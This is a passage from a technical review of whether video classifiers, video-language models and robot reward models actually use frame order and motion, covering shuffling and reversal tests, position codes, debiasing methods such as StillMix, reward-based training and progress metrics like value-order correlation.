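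Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, measured what each kind of visual information adds. Sixteen openly available models answered 600 questions from the benchmark Video-MME with each of four inputs: a black screen, one repeated frame, shuffled frames and the original video. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 38%, 48%, 63% and 70%, respectively. It gained 8 points from seeing the frames in order, the most of any model. Most of the benefit of video came from seeing a variety of frames, in whatever order.

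Lee's conclusion that none of these models uses order goes too far, because the same model can respond very differently to shuffling on other questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51% on Lee's questions with the frames in order and 52% with them shuffled. But when Luan and colleagues shuffled the frames for the same model, its accuracy fell from 54% to 41% on TVBench and from 34% to 25% on TOMATO, another benchmark designed to resist single-frame answers. On TimeBlind's minimal pairs, Li and colleagues found that shuffling cut GPT-5's score almost to zero. The small effects on ordinary benchmarks seem to come largely from the questions, so Lee's other description of the finding, as one about benchmark quality rather than capability, is better.

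A model can also ignore frame order that another model uses. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested two specialised classifiers and eight video-language models on videos of facial expressions. Shuffling the frames lowered the classifiers' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, by about 15%, but barely changed the scores of most of the language models. On one set of 495 videos, the classifier MAE-DFER fell from 0.36 to 0.30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 0.38 to 0.36. The classifiers' drop shows that the order of the frames contained useful information. But Gemini matched MAE-DFER while hardly using order, so the task did not require it.

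### What an average can hide

If shuffling the frames makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same even though frame order decided twenty answers. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) warns that changes can cancel out in this way. In 38 of its 41 estimates of the advantage of ordered frames, the margin of error included zero. One comparison had only 105 questions, on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37% with ordered frames and 40% with shuffled ones. The margin of error on the 37% runs from 27% to 47%, so a real effect of several points could easily go unnoticed.

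Shuffling can also affect some kinds of questions more than others. In *Moment-Video* (2026), which tests whether models notice brief events, shuffling cut Qwen 3.6-27B's accuracy on counting questions from 21% to 11%. Its accuracy did not fall on questions about whether an event was visible, which makes sense because a visible event remains visible in a shuffled video.

It is better to compare answers one at a time or, if the evaluator gives numerical scores, to compare each run's scores for the original and shuffled frames. Several random shuffles are needed to separate the effect of order from the luck of a particular shuffle. Rahman used three shuffles for the main conditions and treated differences under about 2.5 points across a benchmark as noise.

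### When the correct answer moves with the frames

A drop in accuracy after shuffling is evidence that a model uses order, but only if shuffling leaves the correct answer unchanged. Ahn and colleagues rearranged the events in instructional videos and asked models to list them in the order shown, so the correct answer changed too. In one video, someone arranges stones in a circle, lights pine needles inside it and ends up with ashes. GPT-4o gave the right order. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the stones and the ashes, it gave the same order as before, which was now wrong.

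On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o ordered all the events correctly in 41% of the original videos and 2% of the rearranged ones. The drop mostly shows that GPT-4o did not follow the new order, because it repeated its original answer for 80% of the videos that it got right before the rearrangement and wrong afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved similarly. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

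GPT-4o could follow the order of events when it had no familiar story to rely on. When Ahn and colleagues joined unrelated clips, the model listed the events correctly in 80% of videos with four events and 52% of those with eight. An evaluator that knows how a task normally goes might likewise rely on that knowledge and assume that the steps happened in the usual order.

### Shuffled video is unfamiliar

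Shuffled clips can disrupt a network's predictions simply by being unusual, as frozen clips did with C3D. Feng, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Are you Struggling?*, trained networks to recognise when people were struggling to assemble pipes, pitch a tent or solve a puzzle. When they shuffled the frames only at test time, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. When the networks were also trained on shuffled frames, they did much better, though still worse than with ordered ones. The frames were therefore useful even without their order.

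The shuffled frames contained useful information that the networks trained on ordered video could not use. Hands jump from place to place in a shuffled clip, which might itself look like fumbling. Retraining networks on shuffled frames gives a better idea of how much order adds to the task, while testing without retraining measures how badly shuffling disrupts an existing network. An auditor cannot settle how much an existing evaluator relied on order by retraining a copy. The retraining results are still a reason not to treat the whole drop in performance as a measure of that reliance.

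Luan and colleagues instead used shuffled training as a control. They taught models to recognise motion from synthetic clips in which frame order matters, trained a control model on the same clips with the frames shuffled, and tested both on ordinary ordered video. On TOMATO, Qwen3.5-9B improved by about 22 points with ordered training and by 4 points with shuffled training. Those 4 points probably reflect new answering habits. On questions about speed, both kinds of training made the model answer "accelerating" or "decelerating" in about two thirds of cases, up from 9%. Those answers were right 96% of the time after ordered training but only 55% of the time after shuffled training, which is close to chance.

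### Timestamps and position codes

A video-language model can learn the order of frames from position codes and timestamps as well as from the images. Each frame carries a position code, a number that marks its place in the sequence, and some models also receive the time in words before each frame. If an experimenter shuffles the images but lets each one keep its original code or timestamp, the model might still reconstruct the order, so an unchanged score would not mean that the model ignores order. A careful shuffling test therefore has to specify what happens to the codes and timestamps as well as the images.

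Rahman varied the images, timestamps and position codes separately in seven models from three families. Two of the families, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, get almost identical results on the usual tests. On TempCompass, a benchmark of short videos, seeing the full video instead of a single frame raised their accuracy by 21 and 22 points, and shuffling the frames lowered it by 15 and 17 points.

Shuffling the images lowered Molmo2's accuracy by 18 to 29 points, and scrambling only the position codes while leaving the images in order lowered it nearly as much. Scrambling only the position codes lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

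Rahman also made the images and codes contradict each other. The 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 correctly named the reversed direction of movement 60% of the time when shown a reversed clip with matching codes. When Rahman kept the reversed images but restored the codes of the original order, Molmo2 named the reversed direction 8% of the time and the original direction 67% of the time. Qwen3-VL of the same size named the reversed direction 79% of the time with matching codes and 65% of the time with contradictory ones.

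Molmo2 seems to take the order of events largely from the position codes, and Qwen3-VL from the sequence of images. The contradictory input is artificial and all seven models are small, so this may not hold for larger ones. But it means we can't tell from a drop in performance under shuffling where a model got the order. An evaluator could use the position codes, which also mark how far into the video each frame comes, instead of any visible sign of progress. The contradictory-input test requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot run it on most commercial systems.

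### Reversal, single frames and segments

Other changes to a video can separate explanations that a full shuffle mixes together.

| Change | What it preserves | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every frame | All the images | Order matters, the position of a particular frame matters, or the input is too strange |
| Reverse the video | All the images and smooth movement | The direction of time matters |
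| Repeat a single frame | One image | Other frames matter, in some order or none |
| Keep only the first or last part | Movement within that part | The missing part contains useful evidence |
| Shuffle all but the last frame | All the images and the final state | The order of the earlier frames matters, or the input is too strange |

Comparing a single frame with a shuffled video helps distinguish needing several frames from needing them in order. In Rahman's tests, scores on questions about speed were 11 points higher with the full video than with a single frame, but shuffling lowered them by at most 5 points. Widely spaced positions can show that something moved fast, even when the frames are out of order. The choice of frame also matters. For questions about which event came first, Rahman's single frame was the opening one, which often shows the answer. Both families did better with that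 frame alone than with all the frames shuffled.

Reversing the frames is a more specific test than shuffling them, because a model that follows their order should name the opposite event, while a confused model should make scattered errors. Luan and colleagues reversed TOMATO clips whose answer has an opposite, such as "accelerating". Qwen3.5-9B gave the opposite answer 20% of the time before the researchers trained it and 55% after, while Qwen3-VL-8B went from 26% to 47%. This is good evidence that both models had begun to follow the direction of events.

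Reversed videos can also be implausible. A reversed recording of a building going up looks like a demolition, but models tend to label it "being constructed". Rahman found that for six of seven models, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers on reversed clips were correct for the forward version, compared with about 37% if errors were random. Reversal works best for events that look natural in both directions, such as a car driving past.

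Keeping only part of a video tests which parts contain the evidence. Song and colleagues found that either half of a video gave a median of 92% of the accuracy achieved with the full video, and one continuous tenth gave 78%. A segment keeps its movement intact, so these figures do not measure reliance on frame order. But if an evaluator gives the same scores from the last tenth of each run as from the whole run, it probably uses little of what came earlier.

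### Keeping the last frame in place

The most serious problem with a full shuffle for evaluators is that it usually changes the last frame. A random shuffle of 32 frames keeps the original last frame in place only one time in 32. An evaluator that uses only the last frame will therefore react strongly to shuffling, even though it ignores the process.

Suppose a five-frame video shows a robot putting a cup on a shelf, and the cup is on the shelf only in the last two frames. An endpoint-only evaluator gives 1 if the last frame shows the cup on the shelf and 0 otherwise, so the original video scores 1. After a random shuffle, one of the two successful frames comes last 40% of the time, so the average score falls to 0.4. The score falls even though this evaluator ignores the order of events, so a drop after shuffling does not show that an evaluator follows that order.

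If the auditor keeps the last frame in place and shuffles the other four, this evaluator always gives 1, which shows that it ignores their order. The auditor must also keep the first frame in place to test an evaluator that subtracts the progress at the start from the progress at the end, and must keep the whole last second of video in place to test one that looks at that second. Luan and colleagues take a similar precaution with clips of objects moving at a constant speed. They match the start point, end point and path length to those in clips of objects that speed up or slow down, so that a model cannot use these features to tell the two kinds of clip apart.

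The following table shows how the scores of four simple evaluators respond.

| Evaluator | Shuffle every frame | Shuffle all but the last frame | Keep the order but replace the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the last frame | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| Averages all the frames | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes a little |
| Counts the frames | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
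| Follows the order of events | Changes | Changes | Usually changes |

Even when the last frame stays in place, a changed score does not mean the evaluator judges the process well. In the shuffled video, the cup may reach the shelf, return to the table and then jump back to the shelf. An evaluator could reasonably give this a lower score because the run looks clumsy, or the score could change because the evaluator failed to interpret the video.

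Realistic reorderings avoid this problem. In the kettle refund, the agent could issue the refund first and check eligibility afterwards. The record contains the same steps and the customer still gets $40, but the agent has broken the policy, so a process-sensitive evaluator should give a lower score. If the agent instead reads the policy before looking up the order, it breaks no rule, and the score should not change.

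## Did debiasing make video models attend to the action?

Shuffling tests and edited clips can reveal a bias, but they don't change the model. Since 2019, researchers have also tried to train models not to rely on static cues, which they call *debiasing*. Ordinary test scores can't show whether this worked, because the test clips still contain the usual static cues, and a model that stops using them may even score lower. Clips with misleading backgrounds are a better test, but a model trained on pasted backgrounds may do well on them just because it is used to pasted backgrounds. The most convincing gains are on footage or cues that the training did not cover.

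### Hiding the scene from the network

In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi and colleagues (2019) trained a main network to recognise the action and a second classifier to predict the place from the main network's internal features. Training also adjusts the main network to make this classifier fail, usually by reversing the sign of the gradient that the classifier sends back. If this works, the features no longer reveal the place. Choi and colleagues also covered up the people in some clips and penalised the network for confidently predicting an action with no actor in view.

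Li, Liu and colleagues compared this method with several other remedies by retraining the same networks with each. They tested the networks on SCUBA clips, which have replaced backgrounds, and on the frozen SCUFO clips, where lower accuracy is better. On Kinetics, the adversarial method lowered Swin-T's ordinary accuracy from 74% to 72% and left its SCUBA accuracy at about 42%. Its SCUFO accuracy worsened, rising from 18% to 21%. With TSM on UCF101, the method lowered SCUBA accuracy from 26% to 20%.

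The test used a rival team's version of the method, so it may understate how well the original works. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested a network that Choi's team had already trained, and it did about as well as networks trained first on ordinary photographs. The method is also limited because a classifier that names places does not stop the main network from relying on a swimsuit.

### Choosing different training clips

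Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, left the network alone and changed how often it saw each clip. They gave every clip a weight and measured the bias of the weighted dataset as

B = 1 − R / H,

where R is the average loss of a simple classifier that sees only still-frame features, and H is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything. B is 0 if stills reveal nothing about the action and 1 if they reveal it completely. The procedure alternates between two steps. It trains the classifier to predict the action from stills, then shifts weight towards the clips that the classifier gets wrong. Billiards clips with a pool table in view end up with low weights, and clips of people pushing each other with high ones. Li and Vasconcelos then kept only the highest-weighted 75%, 50% or 25% of clips.

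The first test of this used a problem in which the right answer was known. Handwritten digits were coloured so that each number had its own colour. A network trained on them did well on coloured test digits but, at the strongest bias, scored close to guessing on grey ones. Reweighting improved its accuracy on the grey digits.

No comparable unbiased test exists for video, so Li and Vasconcelos trained the network I3D on 12 Kinetics classes and tested it on the same classes in HMDB51, which draws on films. Debiasing raised its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the right clips above the wrong ones, from 61.5% to between 63.1% and 63.5%. The gain is small, but it held even with three quarters of the training clips removed. In 7 of the 12 classes, precision tended to rise as bias fell. In the other five, the two datasets may share the same static cues, in which case relying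 on those cues would still help on HMDB51.

I3D also became a little more sensitive to the direction of time. Li and Vasconcelos measured the distance between its features for a clip and for the same clip reversed. Training on the least biased quarter of UCF101 raised this distance from 1.76 to 1.96, whereas training on a random quarter gave 1.78. A larger distance means that reversing the clip changes the features more, but not that the network interprets the reversal correctly.

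The weights were learned from the training and test clips together, so the fall in accuracy on the reweighted test clips is partly a result of the weighting itself. The HMDB51 result avoids this problem because its clips were not used to weight Kinetics. But reweighting can only choose among existing clips. If every clip with a piano shows someone playing it, no set of weights will teach a network that a piano can be present without being played.

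### Adding or replacing backgrounds

Other researchers made the missing combinations themselves. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, picked one frame k of a clip and blended it faintly into every frame j:

x̂_j = (1 − λ) x_j + λ x_k,

with λ between 0 and 0.3. The added frame is the same throughout, so it cancels when one subtracts each frame from the next, and the movement survives at slightly lower contrast. Wang and colleagues then trained the network to give the blended clip and the original similar features. They called this Background Erasing.

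Wang and colleagues used Background Erasing in pretraining without action labels, where a network learns to recognise which clips come from the same video. The network can do this by matching backgrounds, so it has little need to follow movement. After pretraining on Kinetics and further training with labels, I3D scored 87% on UCF101 with Background Erasing and 70% without it. The gain was 19 points on HMDB51 and 14.5 on Diving48, the diving dataset in which the background is no help. When Wang and colleagues cropped HMDB51 clips to the actors, the gain was 16 points, compared with 18 on the full clips.

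These large gains did not carry over to training with labels from the start. In the comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, Background Erasing raised Swin-T's SCUBA accuracy by less than 2 points on Kinetics and not at all on HMDB51. This is probably because the blended frame comes from the same video. A faint extra image of a golf course still matches the label "golf", so training doesn't push the network to ignore it.

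ActorCutMix and FAME instead paste the foreground of a video onto a different background. ActorCutMix cuts out the people using a person detector's boxes, and FAME cuts out the moving regions. Neither noticeably lowered Swin-T's ordinary accuracy on Kinetics. Its accuracy on SCUBA rose from 42% to 46% with ActorCutMix and to 49% with FAME.

### Mixing in misleading still frames

An actor's clothes and equipment move with the actor, so no cut-out can separate them from the action. StillMix, the method that Li, Liu and colleagues proposed, does not try to find the misleading part of the picture. It has three steps:

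1. Train a reference network to name the action from single frames. It sees no movement, so it can use only static cues.
2. Run the reference network on frames from the training clips and store those for which it is most confident, whatever the cue.
3. Blend a stored frame z, repeated T times to make a motionless clip, into some of the training clips x.

The blended clip and its label are

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ) Tile(z, T), ỹ = y,

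where λ is random and often close to 0.5. For example, a half-transparent golfer on a golf course might appear throughout a clip of someone playing the violin, and the label remains "playing violin". The same still appears over many different actions during training, so neither the course nor the golfer's clothes predict the label.

Keeping the label unchanged is essential to StillMix. For TSM pretrained on photographs, StillMix raised contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 (the share of SCUBA clips that the network gets right only when they move) from 6.5% to 33%. When Li, Liu and colleagues instead divided the label between the two actions in proportion to the blend, contrasted accuracy was 5%. Using the reference network to choose the stills mattered much less, since random stills gave 31%.

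The table shows their results for Swin-T on Kinetics. In the clips with a frozen figure, a motionless person from a different action stands beside the moving actor. ARAS is the collection of real footage of actions in unusual places.

| Training | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | SCUFO (lower is better) | Contrasted accuracy | Frozen figure added | ARAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 25.3% | 60.2% |
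| Adversarial scene loss | 72.2% | 42.3% | 21.5% | 24.5% | 27.1% | 60.3% |
| Background Erasing | 73.9% | 43.4% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 26.7% | 59.8% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 28.6% | 29.0% | 61.2% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 30.0% | 29.5% | 60.4% |
| StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 39.4% | 30.8% | 62.5% |

They trained each network only once on Kinetics, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

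### Did the background remedies make clothing matter more?

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that ActorCutMix and FAME improved SCUBA scores partly by making networks rely more on the actor's appearance. Their evidence is that SCUFO accuracy rose too. It rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons across two networks and three datasets, but six of those increases were under 2 points. TSM's SCUFO accuracy on Kinetics fell from 17.2% to 16.3% with ActorCutMix.

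A network that handles unfamiliar backgrounds better should label more clips correctly with or without motion, so some rise in accuracy is expected on both. On Kinetics, Swin-T's SCUFO accuracy was 44% of its SCUBA accuracy both with and without FAME, so appearance seems to have mattered as much as before. But the ratio rose from 47% to 52% with FAME on HMDB51, and from 14% to 20% with ActorCutMix on UCF101.

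The frozen figures are a more direct test. When Li, Liu and colleagues compared only the two actions present in each HMDB51 clip, Swin-T chose the moving person's action 85% of the time without a remedy, 82% with FAME, 81% with ActorCutMix and 92% with StillMix. On Kinetics, FAME and ActorCutMix raised this rate by about one percentage point. It is safe to conclude that the background remedies did not cure the reliance on the actor's appearance, but the evidence that they made it worse is mixed.

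StillMix's advantage also depends partly on the test, since each method did best on the test most like its own training. StillMix trains a network to disregard anything motionless, and it did best on SCUFO, whose clips are entirely motionless. FAME trains on replaced backgrounds and did best on SCUBA, which has replaced backgrounds. A SCUFO score of 5.5% is also not clearly better than 18%, because an actor's posture can be valid evidence.

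### Results on real footage and other datasets

The gains are smaller on unedited video. StillMix raised Swin-T's accuracy on ARAS by 2.3 points and TSM's by 1.8, while FAME changed neither by more than half a point. The ARAS results are better evidence than the SCUFO scores, because another team built ARAS and it contains no blended or pasted images.

Li, Liu and colleagues also froze networks trained on one dataset and trained only a final classifier on another. StillMix raised TSM's accuracy from 62% to 66% for networks moved from HMDB51 to UCF101, and from 67% to 70% for those moved from Kinetics to HMDB51. But VideoMix, a general technique for combining clips that isn't aimed at static bias, reached 69% in the second case, so some of StillMix's benefit there may come from more varied training clips.

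StillMix lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, and Li, Liu and colleagues do not appear to have tuned it on the bias tests. They chose its settings on held-out training clips. For TSM on Kinetics, they blended stills into a quarter of the clips, although blending them into half would have raised contrasted accuracy from 36% to 39% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a point.

StillMix helped UniformerV2, the stronger network trained partly on still images, much less. UniformerV2's accuracy went from 44.0% to 43.2% on SCUFO and from 82.0% to 82.4% on ARAS. It was far better than a debiased Swin-T on real actions in unusual places, even though it relied more on stills. Broader training seems to have helped more than debiasing, perhaps because UniformerV2 had seen more kinds of places.

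### Separating still and moving features

More recent work has tried to keep the static information but confine it to a separate network. In 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues trained two networks side by side. One received normal video, while the other could not use time because it either averaged separate frames or received shuffled or frozen clips. A penalty pushed the first network's features to be statistically independent of the second's, and some versions added an adversarial scene loss like that of Choi and colleagues.

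On UCF101, the version with shuffled and frozen clips but no scene loss lowered TimeSformer's ordinary accuracy by half a point. On clips with swapped backgrounds, TimeSformer predicted the person's action 26% of the time, up from 20%. Adding the scene loss made little difference. The results were worse on the 32 Kinetics classes that people struggle to recognise when the frames are out of order, where a network that follows movement ought to benefit most. Ordinary accuracy fell from 81% to between 70% and 78%, and the version with the smallest share of background errors was also the least accurate overall. Greater independence between the two sets of features did not reliably mean less bias.

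Zhou and colleagues showed a network only the people, cut out of the video, and gave a two-branch network both the full video and the cut-outs. They also trained some networks on extra clips with the people pasted onto photographs of unrelated places. They tested the networks on 50 Kinetics classes, on swapped clips, and on Mimetics, the unedited videos of people miming.

| Network | Ordinary clips | Swapped clips: person's action | Swapped clips: background's action | Mimetics |
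|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 50% | 10% | 23% | 6.9% |
| Full video, with pasted clips in training | 47% | 15% | 14% | 10.2% |
| People only | 23% | 23% | 2% | 9.5% |
| Two branches | 52% | 13% | 20% | 7.9% |
| Two branches, with pasted clips in training | 40% | 24% | 8% | 9.1% |

Removing the background nearly eliminated background errors but halved ordinary accuracy. The two-branch network improved slightly on every measure. Training on pasted clips helped more, but it lowered these two networks' accuracy on ordinary clips by 3 to 12 points. The swapped test clips are also pasted together, so a network might improve on them by getting used to cut-out people. Mimetics avoids this problem because its clips are not pasted together. Gains on Mimetics were 1 to 3 points, and every network was still wrong about nine times in ten.

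For language models that accept video, Zhou and colleagues changed only the prompt. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider the person and ignore the background reduced background errors on swapped clips by 4.75 points. They then had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, giving it the score of each before it wrote the next, and the best prompt reduced these errors by 9.85 points. They tuned the prompts on a quarter of the swapped clips and tested them on the rest, which had been edited in the same way. Ignoring the background is always right on such clips, but on ordinary video it can discard useful evidence, as happened with the people-only network.

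### Rewarding correct answers

By 2026, researchers were also training video-language models by reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. The model produces several answers to a question, a program rewards those that match the known answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (October 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way on questions about computer-generated videos of colliding objects, with a small extra reward for putting the answer in the required format. It then tested the model on 105 new questions with the video frames in order, shuffled, or missing.

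| Input | Correct before training | Correct after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 39 (37.1%) | 44 (41.9%) | +5 |
| Frames shuffled | 42 (40.0%) | 45 (42.9%) | +3 |
| No frames | 18 (17.1%) | 29 (27.6%) | +11 |

Training raised accuracy modestly when the model saw the frames in order (first row), but almost as much when they were shuffled, so there is little sign that the model learned to use their order. Accuracy rose most with no frames, which cannot reflect better vision. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Without frames, the untrained model scored below that, and training brought it roughly to that level. It may have learned to give a readable answer even without frames, or learned which answers are common. The benefit of seeing the video in order rather than seeing no frames fell from 20 points to 14.

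The sample is too small to rule out a real gain with ordered frames, for which the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.1. The interval for the gain without frames runs from 0.9 to 20.6 points. The pattern also differed between models. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B went from doing slightly worse with ordered frames than with shuffled ones to doing 12 points better. That could be a real gain in the use of order, but in 41 such comparisons, a couple of differences would be expected to look clear by chance.

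Training only on synthetic videos also made the 8B model worse on real ones. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 44% on questions about the timing of everyday events and from 62% to 37% on a broader benchmark. Adding questions about real videos to the training reduced these losses to 1 and 2 points. The 4B model improved on both tests even without the real videos, so the method does not always cause this damage.

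### Rewarding answers that change with the video

A reward for correct answers gives a lucky guess the same score as an answer based on the movement. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a reward for responding to changes in the video. For each training question, a text-only language model judges whether the answer would change if the video were mirrored or reversed. For example, reversing a video should change the answer to "Is the door opening or closing?" but not to "What colour is the door?" The video model then answers the question eight times for the original video and eight times for an altered copy. An answer for the original earns 1 if it is correct. An answer for the copy earns credit for differing from the original answer if the language model judged that the alteration would change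 it, and for matching it otherwise.

A further bonus links the two sets. A correct answer on the original earns 1 + 0.3b, where b is the share of answers on the copy that responded properly. If half did, the reward is 1.15. Answers on the copy earn a similar bonus, at half the overall weight, and also train the model. Earlier methods used the altered video only to adjust rewards for the original, which Du and colleagues argue has little effect. If every correct answer to a question earns 1.3 instead of 1, the bonus largely disappears when the training algorithm rescales the rewards within the group.

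DyBench, built to test the method, has 1,507 pairs of videos with the same scene and question but different answers. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers correctly for both videos. Qwen3-VL-8B got 50% of pairs right before training, 52% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data and 58% after training with the new method. The new method did not reduce the model's accuracy on two general video benchmarks.

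DyBench also shows why scoring pairs matters. When the model had only the question text, its accuracy on individual videos rose from 28% to 37% during training, similar to the gain without frames in the collision study. Its pair accuracy rose only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so this improvement could hardly affect the main result.

Many DyBench pairs use reversal or mirroring, as the training did, but two results come from other kinds of pairs. On TimeBlind, another team's set of filmed minimal pairs, the share of instances with all four answers right rose from 28% to 36% with the new reward, compared with 30.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For DyBench questions about which of two events came first, Du and colleagues swapped whole segments instead of reversing the video. Pair accuracy on these questions rose from 60% to 70.5%, but ordinary reinforcement learning reached 66%, so the new reward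 accounts for less than half of the gain.

The method hardly improved answers to questions about the direction of movement, even though training included mirrored videos. Pair accuracy on those questions rose from 18% to 20%, compared with 6% for guessing. The reward may be too vague for this task. When a video of a car driving left is mirrored, any answer except "left" is rewarded, including "up".

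## Do robot reward models track the task or the passing of time?

Unlike a video classifier, which only has to name an action, a robot reward model has to judge how well a task is going, often second by second. When a run goes well, the task advances as time passes, so a model can produce a convincing progress curve just by raising its score with every frame. Only a run with a setback can show whether the model is tracking the task or elapsed time.

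### How a vision-language model becomes a reward model

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. To turn one into a robot reward model, a developer gives it frames from a run, a goal and a question. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) compares such models by how they represent the current state of the task, how the user specifies the goal, and what form the output takes. The goal can be a sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf", a picture of the finished task or a demonstration.

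Liang and colleagues sort the models by what their outputs measure. RoboReward scores a run's outcome from 1 to 5. TOPReward estimates progress from the probability the model assigns to an answer saying the task is complete. *RynnValue* (2026) predicts how many seconds remain. Robometer gives a progress value, a judgment of success and a preference between two runs.

Some developers only write a prompt for the underlying model. Others train it further on recordings of robots, for which they need a correct score for every frame. Demonstrations rarely include these scores. The easiest substitute is the fraction of time that has passed, so the frame 5 seconds into a 20-second demonstration gets 0.25. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that such labels can only rise. In one of its examples, the label kept rising while a slipping grip put wrinkles back into a cloth.

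Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to compare a "before" state with an "after" state. People first divided each demonstration into steps, and every state received a progress value Φ between 0 and 1. The model then learned to predict a signed change H:

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) if the task advanced,

H = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before if it went backwards.

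An advance from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance, so H = 0.5. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 loses half of the robot's progress, so H = −0.5. Training therefore includes negative examples, but they are pairs of demonstration frames in reverse order, which may not look much like a robot dropping a cup.

### Scores that rise whatever happens

In *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a robot's run and asked it to estimate the completion percentage at each frame. When the frames were in order, the estimates tended to rise steadily whether or not the robot was making progress. They suspect that the model had learned from ordered videos to treat the order of frames as a sign of progress.

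Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames before asking the model for completion percentages, then sorts the answers back into order. This prevents the model from inferring a frame's time from its position. The first frame stays in place as a starting point because many robot videos are plausible backwards. For instance, a video of someone opening a drawer, played in reverse, looks much like someone closing it.

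Ma and colleagues tried this on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. A controller that succeeded about half the time ran each task 1,000 times. Without shuffling, the scores rose similarly for successes and failures. With shuffling, the scores for successful runs mostly followed the true order, while those for failed runs ranged from perfect order to complete reversal. Ma and colleagues then built a success detector that accepted runs whose scores agreed well enough with the true order. It classified 71% of runs correctly, compared with 62% when they asked the model whether the robot had succeeded.

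This detector measures how easily a model can put the frames in order. Failed runs often contain repeated attempts that look alike, so they are hard to sort. But a robot that smoothly puts a cup on the wrong shelf would leave frames that are easy to sort, and the detector would miss the failure. Bad camera angles cause the opposite error by making successful runs hard to sort. In DROID, a large collection of household recordings, the scores had almost no relation to the true order, and Ma and colleagues found that the arm or the object was hidden in many of the worst videos.

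Shuffling also makes the process harder to judge. If a robot must wash a cup before putting it away, a model given shuffled frames may not be able to detect which step came first.

*OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models, like Gemini 1.5 Pro, relied too much on frame order when the frames were not shuffled. *D&A* (2026) reports a different failure, in which frontier models given a simple prompt become success detectors and miss partial progress and setbacks.

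### What value-order correlation measures

To compare models on many datasets, Ma and colleagues introduced *value-order correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's scores and the true time order of the frames. If no two scores are equal,

VOC = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of frames and d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its place in time. VOC is 1 if the scores always rise and −1 if they always fall.

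Suppose a robot lifts a cup, carries it towards a shelf, drops it, then picks it up again and puts it on the shelf. Five frames of this run might get these scores.

| | Start | Lifted | Near the shelf | Dropped | On the shelf | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate evaluator** | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.7 |
| **Clock** | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 1.0 |

The accurate evaluator's scores have ranks 1, 3, 4, 2 and 5, which differ from the time order by 0, 1, 1, −2 and 0. The squared differences add up to 6, so its VOC is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. This is lower than the clock's perfect score of 1, even though the clock doesn't use the video.

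Researchers can avoid penalising the accurate evaluator by using only clean successes, as *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) does. Both evaluators then get 1.0, so VOC no longer scores the clock higher, but it can't tell the two apart either. Even frequent disagreement about setbacks may barely affect the correlation. *UR-VC* corrected time-based labels using the visible state of the cloth. The corrected labels marked a loss of progress in 13% of frames but still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time.

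VOC is more informative when the model receives shuffled frames, as in GVL. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.92 on shuffled videos from one door-opening dataset, so it must have worked out most of the order from the images. But many reward models receive their frames in order, and their developers still report VOC as evidence of quality. Tan and colleagues include a VOC of 0.953 in their main results, alongside a separate measure of progress accuracy. Budzianowski and colleagues are more careful and call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

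### Playing a success backwards

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model tracks the task or just elapsed time by playing a successful run forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. The scores should rise in the first half and fall in the second. The paper's measure, Cycle-VOC, averages how well the scores match the expected direction in each half. A model whose scores rise with time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.

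An evaluator that scores each frame separately can still do well, because the cup leaves the shelf during the backward half. Liu and colleagues therefore also compute Memory-VOC, which is VOC on long successful runs where similar scenes recur, such as when an arm returns to the same position after each of several identical steps. A model that ignores earlier frames cannot distinguish the first return from the third, but one that tracks only elapsed time can, so only high scores on both measures rule out both shortcuts.

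| Evaluator | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
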